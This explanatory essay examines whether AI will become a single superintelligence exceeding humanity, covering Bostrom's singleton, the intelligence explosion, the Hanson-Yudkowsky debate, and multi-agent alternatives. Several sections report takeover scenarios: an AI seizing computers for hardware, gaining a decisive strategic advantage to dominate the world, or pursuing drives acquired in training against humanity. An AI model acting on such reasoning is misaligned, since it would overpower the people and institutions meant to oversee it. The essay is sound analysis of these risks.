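# Will AI development lead to a single superintelligence that exceeds all of humanity combined?

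## What the claim says, and the separate claims inside it

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI far more capable than humans across virtually all domains. Nobody has built one as of December 2026, though executives of AI companies have said they plan to. In the popular version of the idea, ASI is a single mind that outthinks the whole human race put together.

In Davos on 22 January 2026, Elon Musk predicted that by 2030 or 2031 "AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. Firstpost's *Elon Musk warns AI could become smarter than humans* (2026) loosely paraphrased this as "smarter than all of humanity combined". Musk also predicted that AI would be smarter than any one human by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. Musk's dates for the two predictions are about four years apart, so a reader who confuses them will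 misdate the forecast by that much.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers who have warned about such machines for many years, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone on Earth. *Book Review* quotes a passage in which they worry about machine intelligence "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively". But a few lines later they use ASI to mean AI that "exceeds every human at almost every mental task", which compares the machine with people one at a time.

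### Models, copies and compute

What counts as "one machine" depends on what "training" and "model" mean. Developers of today's leading systems start with an enormous array of numbers, called parameters or weights, which they set at random. They feed in data, measure how far the output is from the target, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this on a very large body of general data, then on a smaller body of chosen data. This process is called training, and the finished array is the model. Developers don't write its abilities in by hand. *Book Review* describes them as growing a model without knowing how to craft one, and with little understanding of why it produces a given output.

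Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model. Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, so forecasters often count *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what may follow human-level AI, estimates the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms. The study rounds the product, 11.25, down to tenfold a year and warns that every factor is uncertain.

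A finished model is, in effect, a file. Whoever holds it can run as many copies as their chips allow, each on a different job. A copy can run as an agent, an AI system that uses tools such as a web browser to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. The holder can also pause a copy, back it up, or duplicate it along with everything it has learned while working. Many developers keep the file private, but the developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run it.

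A million copies of one model serving a million people could reasonably be counted as one system or as a million. Writers on superintelligence tend to choose one count without much argument.

### Four claims in one

The prediction of a single superintelligence that exceeds humanity combined contains at least four claims:

- Level: AI exceeds humanity combined.
- Unity: what exceeds humanity is one system and not a population of them.
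- Lead: that system is far ahead of every other AI.
- Path: the present path of large models, agents and growing compute gets there.

Each of these claims can easily be true without the other two. In 2040, a dozen companies might each run a huge fleet of agents, and all the fleets together might do better research, engineering and planning than the human race can. If no fleet could do this alone, and none was more than a few months ahead of the next, level would be true of AI as a whole, but unity and lead would be false. If instead one company's fleet was five years ahead of every rival, but humanity's laboratories, hospitals and ministries together still did better work, only lead would be true. Only unity would be true of a tightly integrated machine that never ran as separate copies, was about as good as a strong university department, and had half a dozen equals elsewhere in the world.

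The claim about the path is slightly different from the other three because it depends on an outcome for the path to lead to. It doesn't require all three to be true, since present methods could take AI past humanity through many evenly matched systems. The other three could also all come true through a different method. Genewein and colleagues list four routes from human-level AI to ASI: further scaling of models, data and compute; a new paradigm of algorithms; groups of agents that are together far more intelligent than their members; and AI that improves AI, the loop behind the idea of an intelligence explosion. The routes can run at the same time, and all but the new paradigm extend things companies already do. If a new paradigm turns out to be necessary, the claim about the path is false, but the claim about the level may still be true.

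Hardly anyone explicitly makes the whole claim. Musk's Davos forecast concerns the level AI will reach. In the same conversation, Musk expected AI to spread very broadly because companies will seek as many customers as they can, and put open models perhaps a year behind closed ones, which comes close to denying that a single AI will have a commanding lead. Musk also commented on the path, naming electrical power as the limiting factor. Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that AI will surpass humans at some point but decline to say how. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online material for their book, they write that "nobody knows" and that it might take a little more scale, one brilliant algorithmic invention, or four more breakthroughs.

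### What "more than humanity combined" could mean

The claim about level is ambiguous, even though it looks like the simplest of the four. At least three measurements could be used to decide whether an AI exceeds humanity, and their results may differ.

One way AI could exceed humanity is in the total amount of cognitive work it does, including all the designing, accounting, diagnosing and translating that people do in a year. Companies already far exceed any individual in this sense. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* illustrates that a company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, provided that somebody can divide the job into tasks that individual people can do. Similarly, a population of AI copies no better than average office workers could do more cognitive work than humanity, given enough chips to run on.

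A stricter measurement compares the AI's answer to a hard problem with the answer from the best-organised human effort that anyone could assemble. Adding people helps much less on this measure. AISafety.info gives the example of general relativity, which Einstein invented but ten thousand average physicists probably would not have. Some rough evidence that the pattern is general comes from the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. One participant reported a tally from four lists of significant advances in science and technology, in which advances per scientist fell by a factor of between a thousand and ten thousand from 1800 to 2000, about as steeply as the number of scientists rose. Other participants answered that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and an informal count isn't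 enough to settle which explanation is right. On either explanation, humanity's best results are not the sum of its people's efforts, so beating those results is a different test for an AI from beating the sum.

AI already passes the results test in some areas. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that, in one run, found, validated and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, which programmers around the world maintain. The claim about level requires AI to pass the results test in virtually every domain.

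The last measurement is victory in a contest. Yudkowsky and Soares use this one when they are being careful. In *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* they call an AI *superhuman* if it is clearly better overall, perhaps only mildly, than the smartest individuals at solving problems and working out what is true. They call it *superintelligent* if individuals and real-world groups are "completely unable to compete" with it in any practically important domain. (Elsewhere in the book they mostly use the two words interchangeably.) But the outcome of a contest depends on more than thinking. It also depends on who holds the factories and power stations, who sees the fight coming, and how much of humanity acts together, which has never been all of it. So an AI could win without exceeding humanity in either work or results, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that superintelligence is "plausibly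 overkill" for causing human extinction. An AI could also produce better answers than any human institution while people keep control of the machines it runs on. Such an AI would not be superintelligent under their definition, which requires the ability to win.

### Bostrom's superintelligence and singleton

Much of this vocabulary goes back to Bostrom. In 1997 he defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field," as quoted in *Superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. His 2014 book defines it more broadly, as any kind of intellect that thinks far better than humans in nearly every field that matters. The later definition refers to humans rather than the best human brains, and neither definition mentions humanity combined.

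Bostrom then distinguishes three types. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and people can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice can't, much as humans can do things that other animals can't. *Superintelligence 5* illustrates the difference between speed and numbers with the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person sped up tenfold would find the answer ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom thinks any of the types could eventually lead to the others, so the distinction concerns what each can do directly.

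Humanity as a whole becomes relevant in the definition of collective superintelligence. *Collective superintelligence*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, EA Forum, requires a collective to vastly outstrip "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Current systems include companies, states and the scientific community, so a bigger corporation would not qualify. Bostrom sets this threshold relative to the early twenty-first century, and remarks that present-day humanity might come close to being superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.

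His other term, *singleton*, concerns power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten or thwart would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone had adopted and enforced on everyone else. Bostrom adds that a singleton "need not be monolithic", since it could contain a huge variety of agents with their own goals, as a liberal state does.

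A singleton therefore does not have to be one mind. A technological lead creates one only once the leader can stop others from catching up. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly by extrapolating the trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, nation states and international bodies. He gave no date, and the forecast could come true without a machine in charge.

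### The bar in *From AGI to ASI*

Genewein and colleagues give the most concrete definition of superintelligence. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far above that level and exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. AlphaGo doesn't qualify because it is superhuman only at the board game Go.

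AGI and ASI are both based on a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks given more weight. A task is simpler if a shorter program can specify it. Genewein and colleagues don't calculate the score for any real system. They use it to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum, on which the exact position of a threshold matters less than a large gap between AGI and ASI. The scale has no natural mark for the level of humanity combined, so someone has to choose where to set that threshold.

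Defining the threshold for artificial superintelligence (ASI) by human performance is difficult because people do better with better tools. In the extreme case, humans could meet any standard by inventing ASI and having it solve the problem. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by limiting the humans to the technology and culture of 2010. Their comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years. An ASI must at least outperform such groups reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. For a group of 50,000, this means the ASI would have about one year to outperform half a million years of expert work.

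This is a demanding standard, but it is still far below all of humanity. Fifty thousand people are roughly one in 160,000 of those alive. They have no modern AI to help them, and they work on one problem while the rest of the world works on millions. The gap is largest when measured by total work and considerably smaller when measured by the quality of results on a given problem, since very few problems have ever had 50,000 coordinated experts working on them for a decade.

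Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI does not require a single unified system. One ASI may consist of millions of instances that act in parallel, and they set the threshold at the level of expert collectives partly to avoid having to separate individuals from groups. Their forecasts about "an ASI" are therefore compatible with one company's fleet of near-identical copies. They also discuss a quite different possibility, in which diverse specialist systems organise themselves through something like a market.

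Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter test called "human obsolescence", under which a system counts as ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of humans. This is the closest of these definitions to the popular claim, because humanity combined would have nothing left to add. They decide against it, in part because the name could mislead. Even if people could contribute no further thinking, they would still be needed to direct the system to work they find worthwhile.

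## The case that one system will pull far ahead

The prediction that one AI will leave all the others behind starts from an argument about machine design. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can, and that one could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control (quoted in Gizmodo). He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century (organism.earth, *All quotes from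 Irving John Good’s*).

Good compared the machine with any one person, not with humanity, and didn't say how many such machines there would be. Later writers, chiefly Bostrom and Yudkowsky, added the steps that lead from fast progress to a single winner. At its strongest, the whole argument goes like this:

1. Designing AI is an intellectual task.
2. An AI that does this task better than people can build a better AI than people can, and its successors can do the same again.
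3. The gains compound, so each improvement makes the next one come sooner or makes it larger.
4. The first project to enter this phase gains more in weeks than its rivals gain in years.
5. A lead that large is a decisive strategic advantage.
6. Its holder has reason to stop rivals from catching up, so a singleton results, and it lasts.

### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

Machines can keep designing better machines without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose a machine designs a successor 10 percent better than itself, the successor improves on that by 5 percent, the next by 2.5 percent, and the gains keep halving. The total improvement will never be much more than a fifth. Yudkowsky compares this process to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out. If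 the average is even 1.0006, the neutron output can double in a tenth of a second. The argument for an explosion holds only if AI research is above the equivalent threshold.

The case also requires the explosion to happen in one place. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises, for a reading group, a chapter on this from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. How much such a lead matters depends on the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts thirty years, a follower one year behind goes through nearly all of it alongside the leader, but if it lasts a week, the leader finishes before the follower starts. Even a follower that has already started may be far less capable when the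 leader reaches superintelligence, because progress is fastest near the end. Leaks of ideas would narrow the gap, and so would a government that seized or regulated the leader's gains.

Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. It's hard to find a clear historical example. Participants in the discussion under Grace's summary proposed the American monopoly on atomic bombs just after 1945. But the Soviet Union had recently survived the loss of a huge territory and most of its industry, so the bombing of a few cities might not have defeated it. Another proposal was the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men overthrew states of millions. Others objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI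 development, replied that an AI would have allies too, and that it might advise one side in a world war and somehow end up in charge afterward.

Bostrom argues that even a benevolent holder of such an advantage would have a reason to use it to form a singleton, which can end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent powers may be unable to solve. He also thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to take the opportunity, partly because it may be more willing to take risks. A government offered even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably decline, but an AI whose goals give enormous weight to the far future might accept.

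In comments under Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Singletons Rule OK*, the economist Robin Hanson worried about the total war that creating a singleton might require. Yudkowsky replied that he had spoken only of large local jumps in capability, and that Hanson had added the war. A system could gain a large lead without deciding to conquer its rivals, so the argument requires both the lead and a decision to conquer them, or at least to hold them down.

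Bostrom says a singleton might remain stable forever if surveillance and other security technologies let it prevent any challenge from inside. It would also have no better-run neighbours to lose people and power to, as badly run states do today. But Bostrom says wider use of cryptography could make a singleton that relies on central control harder to establish.

### Hanson against Yudkowsky

The longest argument over these premises took place on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a fast, local rise in the capability of one AI that improves itself.

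Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are unusually good at improving one another. The company keeps its improvements private until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work, then described the closest real attempt he knew. In 1962 Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but in the early 1970s it lost most of its funding and dispersed. Its inventions had not made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

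Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had left out the most important part, the brain itself. Writing, science and computers all helped people think, but they didn't change the brain. If an AI could redesign its own way of thinking, past growth rates would be a poor guide to its progress. Yudkowsky's favourite evidence was human evolution. Over about five million years the brains of human ancestors grew roughly fivefold, and each further step in intelligence didn't seem to need exponentially more time. An AI might get five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting it or by taking over poorly defended computers. The extra hardware alone could push a system that was improving too slowly to matter over the threshold for rapid self-improvement.

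Yudkowsky's argument that the gains would stay in one system relied on the state of AI in 2008. Researchers then used so many incompatible designs that one program could hardly ever use what another had learned. If two AIs each formed their own concept of an apple, he wrote, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". An improvement would therefore stay with the AI that made it, which could use it to make further improvements.

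Hanson expected the incompatibility to go away. He argued that new technologies start out in a confusing variety of styles, and that once people find out what works, competitors settle on common standards with small variations. Developers who share standards can share improvements, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. Hanson also thought a mind needed a lot of content as well as a good design, and called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. He expected a whole economy of AIs, people and firms to speed up together, with no part able to speed up alone.

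The two also disagreed about how much growth the scenario required. Hanson calculated that an AI that went from unimportant to world-dominating in a week would have to grow in capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude. He added that growth usually depends on dozens of factors, and that anyone who models only two that speed each other up can get a curve that goes to infinity. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might take some years to reach the critical point, then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology, machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, with more growth to follow. A two-year takeoff would still be fast enough for his argument, so readers who take "foom" to mean one week may reject a claim he did not need to make.

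### What deep learning has settled

Neither man predicted how AI would develop, though Good came closer. In 1965 he guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". When Yudkowsky was asked whether he was using neural networks, he answered "emphatically not", because he wanted to understand intelligence before building it.

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the debate, puts Hanson slightly ahead on the predictions that events have since tested. Hanson was most clearly right about how much AI systems could share. Developers have largely converged on neural networks, and mostly on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to transformers helps with language, speech and images. People can even average the parameters of two image generators that started from the same model and get a sensible mixture of both. Hanson was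 also closer on computing power. Yudkowsky thought a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as smart as a human, and that a 1996 one perhaps could too. But progress since 2012 has depended on a huge increase in computing power, which makes it harder for a small, unknown project to pull far ahead.

Yudkowsky was right to doubt Cyc, a project to build intelligence by entering facts by hand, which Hanson had thought promising. He also expected AI to arrive before working software copies of scanned human brains, while Hanson leaned slightly the other way. Yudkowsky argued that no system would reach humanlike performance in a field such as biology research if it could do only that. The general-purpose models of 2026 are closer to that view than to a population of narrow specialists.

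The evidence on whether AI needs human knowledge partly supports both sides. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong evidence that accumulated human skill matters little. Hanson thought it weak evidence, because a narrow tool can work without much knowledge. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out, DeepMind's later system for the more complex game StarCraft II did need human data to get started, and developers train language models on a large share of everything people have written. Feeding raw text to a fairly simple architecture therefore worked, which Hanson had called a fantasy. But that text was the human heritage he said an AI would have to absorb.

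Hanson was right that improvements can spread between AI projects, and they did spread because researchers published their methods for much of the period. But the use of common architectures doesn't show whether a company would publish a method that puts it a year ahead.

The central prediction is still open. In 2008 Yudkowsky described one possible path in which researchers with only partial insight push an AI smoothly up to average human ability, while the AI contributes little to its own improvement. He thought this less likely than a sudden rise and said it would count against him to some degree. It resembles what happened with language models. But he wrote that such an AI should not then pass the level of very smart humans, become mildly superhuman, and keep improving smoothly with no explosion. Models already beat the best people at some tasks, but not at everything. If they come to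 beat them at everything and progress still doesn't speed up sharply, the 2008 account will have failed by its own standard.

### The 2025 version, for systems that developers train

The AI imagined in the 2008 debate improves itself by rewriting its own source code. A trained model has little such code, because its abilities are in billions of parameters that nobody fully understands. To improve itself, it would have to think of a better design or training method, run the training, and test the result, as its developers do. It would also share their main difficulty, because it couldn't be sure that a successor it trained would have the same goals. This process seems slower than the one Yudkowsky first described, though an AI might still carry it out much faster than people do.

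Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight in their 2025 book on what a trained AI would want than on how fast it would improve. Training strengthens whatever produces good scores, so it can leave a system with drives that coincided with good scores during training but no longer do later. They compare this to evolution, which selected people for having descendants and gave them a taste for sweet food. People then invented sweeteners without calories. An AI with drives of its own would pursue things its developers never intended. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that a world arranged to suit it would almost certainly have no place for people, and that people would lose the contest over how to arrange it.

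This argument doesn't require exactly one AI. Several superintelligences that wanted different things could fight or make deals, and either way they wouldn't need to give humanity a share. Yudkowsky had already told Hanson something similar. Even if AIs trade improvements and their whole economy takes off together, people still can't install the improvements in their own brains, so in that economy they are like a country "that no one can invest in". A rival AI would protect people only if it cared about them or gained something from their survival.

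For Yudkowsky and Soares, the prediction of a single winner has become a side issue. Good evidence that many AIs will stay evenly matched would defeat the argument for a singleton but leave most of their own argument intact. And even if everything they say about the danger is right, it gives no reason to expect one system instead of ten.

### Objections and replies

In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better technique still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technique is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group also earns more by selling the technology widely than by keeping it to itself. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone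 else, which he calls conceivable but unlikely.

One participant replied that the leader needn't match the whole economy, since controlling the most important armies might be enough. The leader could also steal what it did not make, the participant argued. Christiano answered that a firm that suddenly became dominant was more likely to have its assets seized than to succeed in seizing other people's. He took more seriously the possibility that one resource could suddenly become far more valuable. If AI research capacity went quickly from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

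Christiano's figure also depends on the size of the project. A project spending a billion dollars needs a 10,000-fold jump to produce ten trillion dollars' worth of effort, while one spending a hundred billion needs only a hundredfold jump. The growth of AI budgets since 2014 has weakened this objection, though it has also made the leading projects much easier for governments to see. Bostrom expects large powers that anticipate an intelligence explosion to monitor such projects or take them over. A takeover would change who has the lead but might not remove it. The Situational Awareness chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* applies the argument to countries. It claims that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage, and treats the race as one between the free world and China.

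In another reply to Christiano, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepts that there may be no sudden jump but argues from historical cases that a gradual takeoff could be enough to give one project a decisive advantage. If AI makes research go ten times faster for everyone, a project six months ahead has a lead worth five years at the old pace. A five-year lead in technology would matter a great deal in many wars. But the followers also speed up, so they still reach any given point six months later. The leader has to turn its advantage into control within those six months, while others can see what it is doing.

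Grace argues that, however fast progress is, all the copies of one AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity working together and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different people and organisations control different copies. Control of a technology is usually divided in this way. A company's operating system may run on most of the world's computers without the company controlling what those computers do. A dominant AI product would become a dominant agent only if the developer kept control of the copies or the copies acted together for purposes of their own.

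In 2008, Hanson objected that Yudkowsky had not shown why returns to self-improvement should stay high. Yudkowsky pointed to the visible flaws in human thinking. He argued that scientists spend so much time on false leads, bad ideas they won't give up, and ordinary bodily needs that fixing this alone might speed up the thinking part of science a thousandfold. Hanson answered that anyone can see a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Hanson seems right that room for improvement is no evidence that improvement is easy, but Yudkowsky's point does support the weaker claim that progress has no special reason to stop at the human level.

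### Which premises are empirical

The premise that designing AI is an intellectual task is the only one that comes close to being true by definition, and even there the work includes building data centres and waiting for experiments to finish. It is nearly as safe to assume, for one round, that an AI better than people at this task would build better AI than people do. The claim that its successors would keep doing so is empirical.

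Whether progress compounds is also an empirical question, and researchers can study it now by measuring how much more progress each increase in research effort produces. The premise about weeks and years depends on both that measurement and the distance between the leading developer and the next. If the loop is fast but three developers move through it almost together, none of them gains the lead that the argument needs.

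Nobody can test directly whether such a lead would give a decisive strategic advantage until somebody has that lead. The available evidence comes from past conquests and nuclear monopolies, and in each case people still disagree about how much the technology contributed. The last premise is partly a prediction about choices. If people control the leading system, they can decide not to use it against rivals, and laws or treaties made beforehand could affect that decision. If they don't control it, the outcome depends on the goals it acquired in training.

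## The case that superhuman capability will be spread over many systems

In Good's argument, one machine both designs the improvements and benefits from them. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks different systems can fill these roles. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he accepts that AI will automate more and more of AI research and that an intelligence explosion could follow, but he expects it to happen across a large collection of tools and products rather than in a single agent that improves itself.

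Other people also expect AI to surpass humans without becoming one mind, but for quite different reasons, such as the price of running large models or the history of human societies.

### Services instead of an agent

Drexler's basic unit is the service, an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources. His standard example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry, because people write about those things. But it would use that knowledge only to translate, and would have no use for a plan about the future of the world. Drexler concludes that a system can have very broad knowledge and still have very narrow aims.

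A fixed set of AI services wouldn't amount to general intelligence, because people will want help with tasks it doesn't cover. Drexler's solution is for some of the services to develop new ones. They interpret a customer's request, ask for clarification, suggest designs, build and test a system, monitor it in use and upgrade it. For example, an engineer who needs a program to check bridge designs asks for one and gets it. Drexler calls this arrangement comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. In his slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), he wrote that the C in CAIS "does the work of" the G in AGI.

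If advances in AI can gradually automate every human task, they can gradually automate the parts of AI research that people still do. Each automated part speeds up work on the rest, which creates a loop of improvement. In 2019, Drexler cited programs that already searched for better network designs and training algorithms, though people still had to decide where the programs should search. Some systems build another system, which goes into use as a stable product after testing, so no system has to rewrite itself.

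Drexler also draws a conclusion about timing. An agent that transforms itself would be harder to build than the services, so he expects the services first. Anyone who built such an agent later would release it into a world that already had superhuman planning and security services, and he thinks the security services could keep it in check. He doesn't see much reason to build one anyway, since a service that provides new services already does what people would want the agent for. (Drexler calls his model mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive, so some of it could fail as a forecast and still be good advice.)

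The standard reply is that an agent that does a whole job is more useful than a set of services that each do part of it. With separate services, a person or an AI has to divide the job, pass the results along, and notice when the plan no longer fits the facts. A person doing this will probably be the slowest part of the process, and an AI doing it would closely resemble the agent Drexler thought unnecessary. Some customers also have goals with no natural end point. An AI that could follow the instruction "make me more money" with very little supervision would sell well, even if the rest of the economy gained nothing from it. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to extinction risk from Yudkowsky's research institute, calls it very likely that a superintelligence would be goal-oriented.

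Drexler can accept part of this reply, because his model includes agents as one kind of product. An AI that coordinates a product launch and stops when the launch is over would fit his model. The remaining disagreement is about whether the most useful agents will have goals that never end.

### What general-purpose agents have changed

In 2019 translation, image recognition and internet search were mostly separate products, and Drexler thought broad ability was best built by combining focused skills like these. Developers instead trained general-purpose models, and one model can now translate, describe a photograph, write code and operate a web browser. Both this and the demand for agents that take on whole jobs support the standard reply.

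Drexler's separation between development and use has held up better. A company usually trains a model, tests it and releases a fixed version, which doesn't retrain itself while booking someone's flight. Most jobs that people give to agents still come to an end. AI contributes to AI research roughly as Drexler described, by taking over parts of a process that also includes other models, tests and people.

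So a typical agent in 2026 does bounded jobs, as Drexler expected, though its abilities are as general as his critics expected. Agents that worked for months on ongoing goals, kept what they learned and chose their own tasks would be much stronger evidence against his view, especially if customers came to prefer them.

### The cost of using the best model for everything

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes the "patchwork AGI hypothesis" that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it individually. In one example, an agent receives a request for a financial report and asks a second agent to find news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results into a report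 that none of them could produce alone.

The example is weaker than it looks, because these agents differ mainly in their tools. One agent with a search engine, a document reader and a place to run code could produce the whole report. Tomašev and colleagues also relied on limits that developers have since reduced. They noted that most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than about three hours. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and an agent that can do more of a job has less need for other agents.

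They also argue that even if one model could do everything, it would be too expensive for most tasks, so businesses would choose cheaper models that are good enough. Developers would then put more effort into routers, programs that send each task to a suitable model.

Suppose a company has 1,000 tasks a day. The best model costs $1 per task. A small model costs 5 cents per task and can do 900 of them. If the company sends everything to the best model, it pays $1,000. It could instead try the small model first, spend another 5 cents per task checking the answers, and send the 100 failures to the best model. It would then pay $50 for the small model, $50 for the checks and $100 for the best model, a total of $200.

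More generally, let *c* be the cost of the small model, *k* the cost of a check, *C* the cost of the best model, and *p* the share of tasks the small model can do. Trying the small model first costs *c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*C* per task. This is less than *C* whenever *p* is greater than (*c* + *k*)/*C*, which is 10 percent in the example, so the small model can be worth trying first even if it fails on most tasks.

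The saving disappears if mistakes are expensive and hard to detect. If sixteen bad answers a day got past the check and each did $50 of damage, the company would lose its whole $800 saving. The saving also disappears if the best model gets much cheaper and nothing else does. If the best model cost 10 cents per task, the company would pay $100 to use it for everything and $110 to try the small one first. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to remain slightly cheaper even if frontier prices fall a lot, but the difference may be too small to cover the cost of routing.

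Costs are therefore a good reason to expect many different systems to do most of the work, but a much weaker reason to expect the best results to come from many systems, since the 100 hardest tasks in the example all go to the same model. A laboratory that wants a new drug is unlikely to choose a worse model to save a few dollars.

It might be hard to notice if a patchwork became generally intelligent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups of agents that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone, over a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also predicts that there will be no distinct moment when AGI arrives, but its reason is that developers in many countries are continuously improving and deploying AI. People might recognise AGI only in retrospect, as they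 do with recessions.

A patchwork could also appear suddenly if somebody introduced a much better orchestrator, the program that divides jobs among the agents. Agents already have common protocols for finding and using one another's skills, so a new orchestrator could draw on many of those skills right away. Tomašev and colleagues raise this possibility mainly as a safety problem, but it also counts against the hope that a patchwork would prevent a large lead, because whoever controlled the orchestrator might gain the abilities of the whole network at once.

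### Intelligence as a social product

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) calls the idea of a single enormous mind that improves itself "almost certainly wrong". It argues that intelligence has always grown by becoming more social. Primate intelligence increased with group size. Language let each generation start from what the last one knew, and writing and law let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what the accounts did for the whole economy, so in a sense the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

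Evans and colleagues expect AI to continue this history through enormous numbers of agents working with people and with each other. Agents can already copy themselves, give the copies parts of a task and combine the results. They compare the outcome to the growth of a city. They also doubt that AI could surpass "human scale" in any clear sense, because human intelligence is already collective.

Their most specific evidence comes from inside single models. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) compares the chains that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produced for 8,262 problems with those from similar models that lacked the extra training in reasoning. Another AI checked the chains for signs of conversation, such as questions with answers, changes of perspective,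 and attempts to reconcile conflicting views. After an adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's chains were about 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective.

Kim and colleagues then tested whether the conversational style helps. They took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found a pattern in its internal activity that goes with expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!". They strengthened this pattern while the model played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Over 1,024 problems, accuracy rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. When they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction, accuracy fell to 23.8 percent.

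In a further experiment, small models trained with rewards only for correct answers and formatting still developed conversational habits. Models that had first learned from examples of dialogue also improved faster early in this training than models that had learned from monologues.

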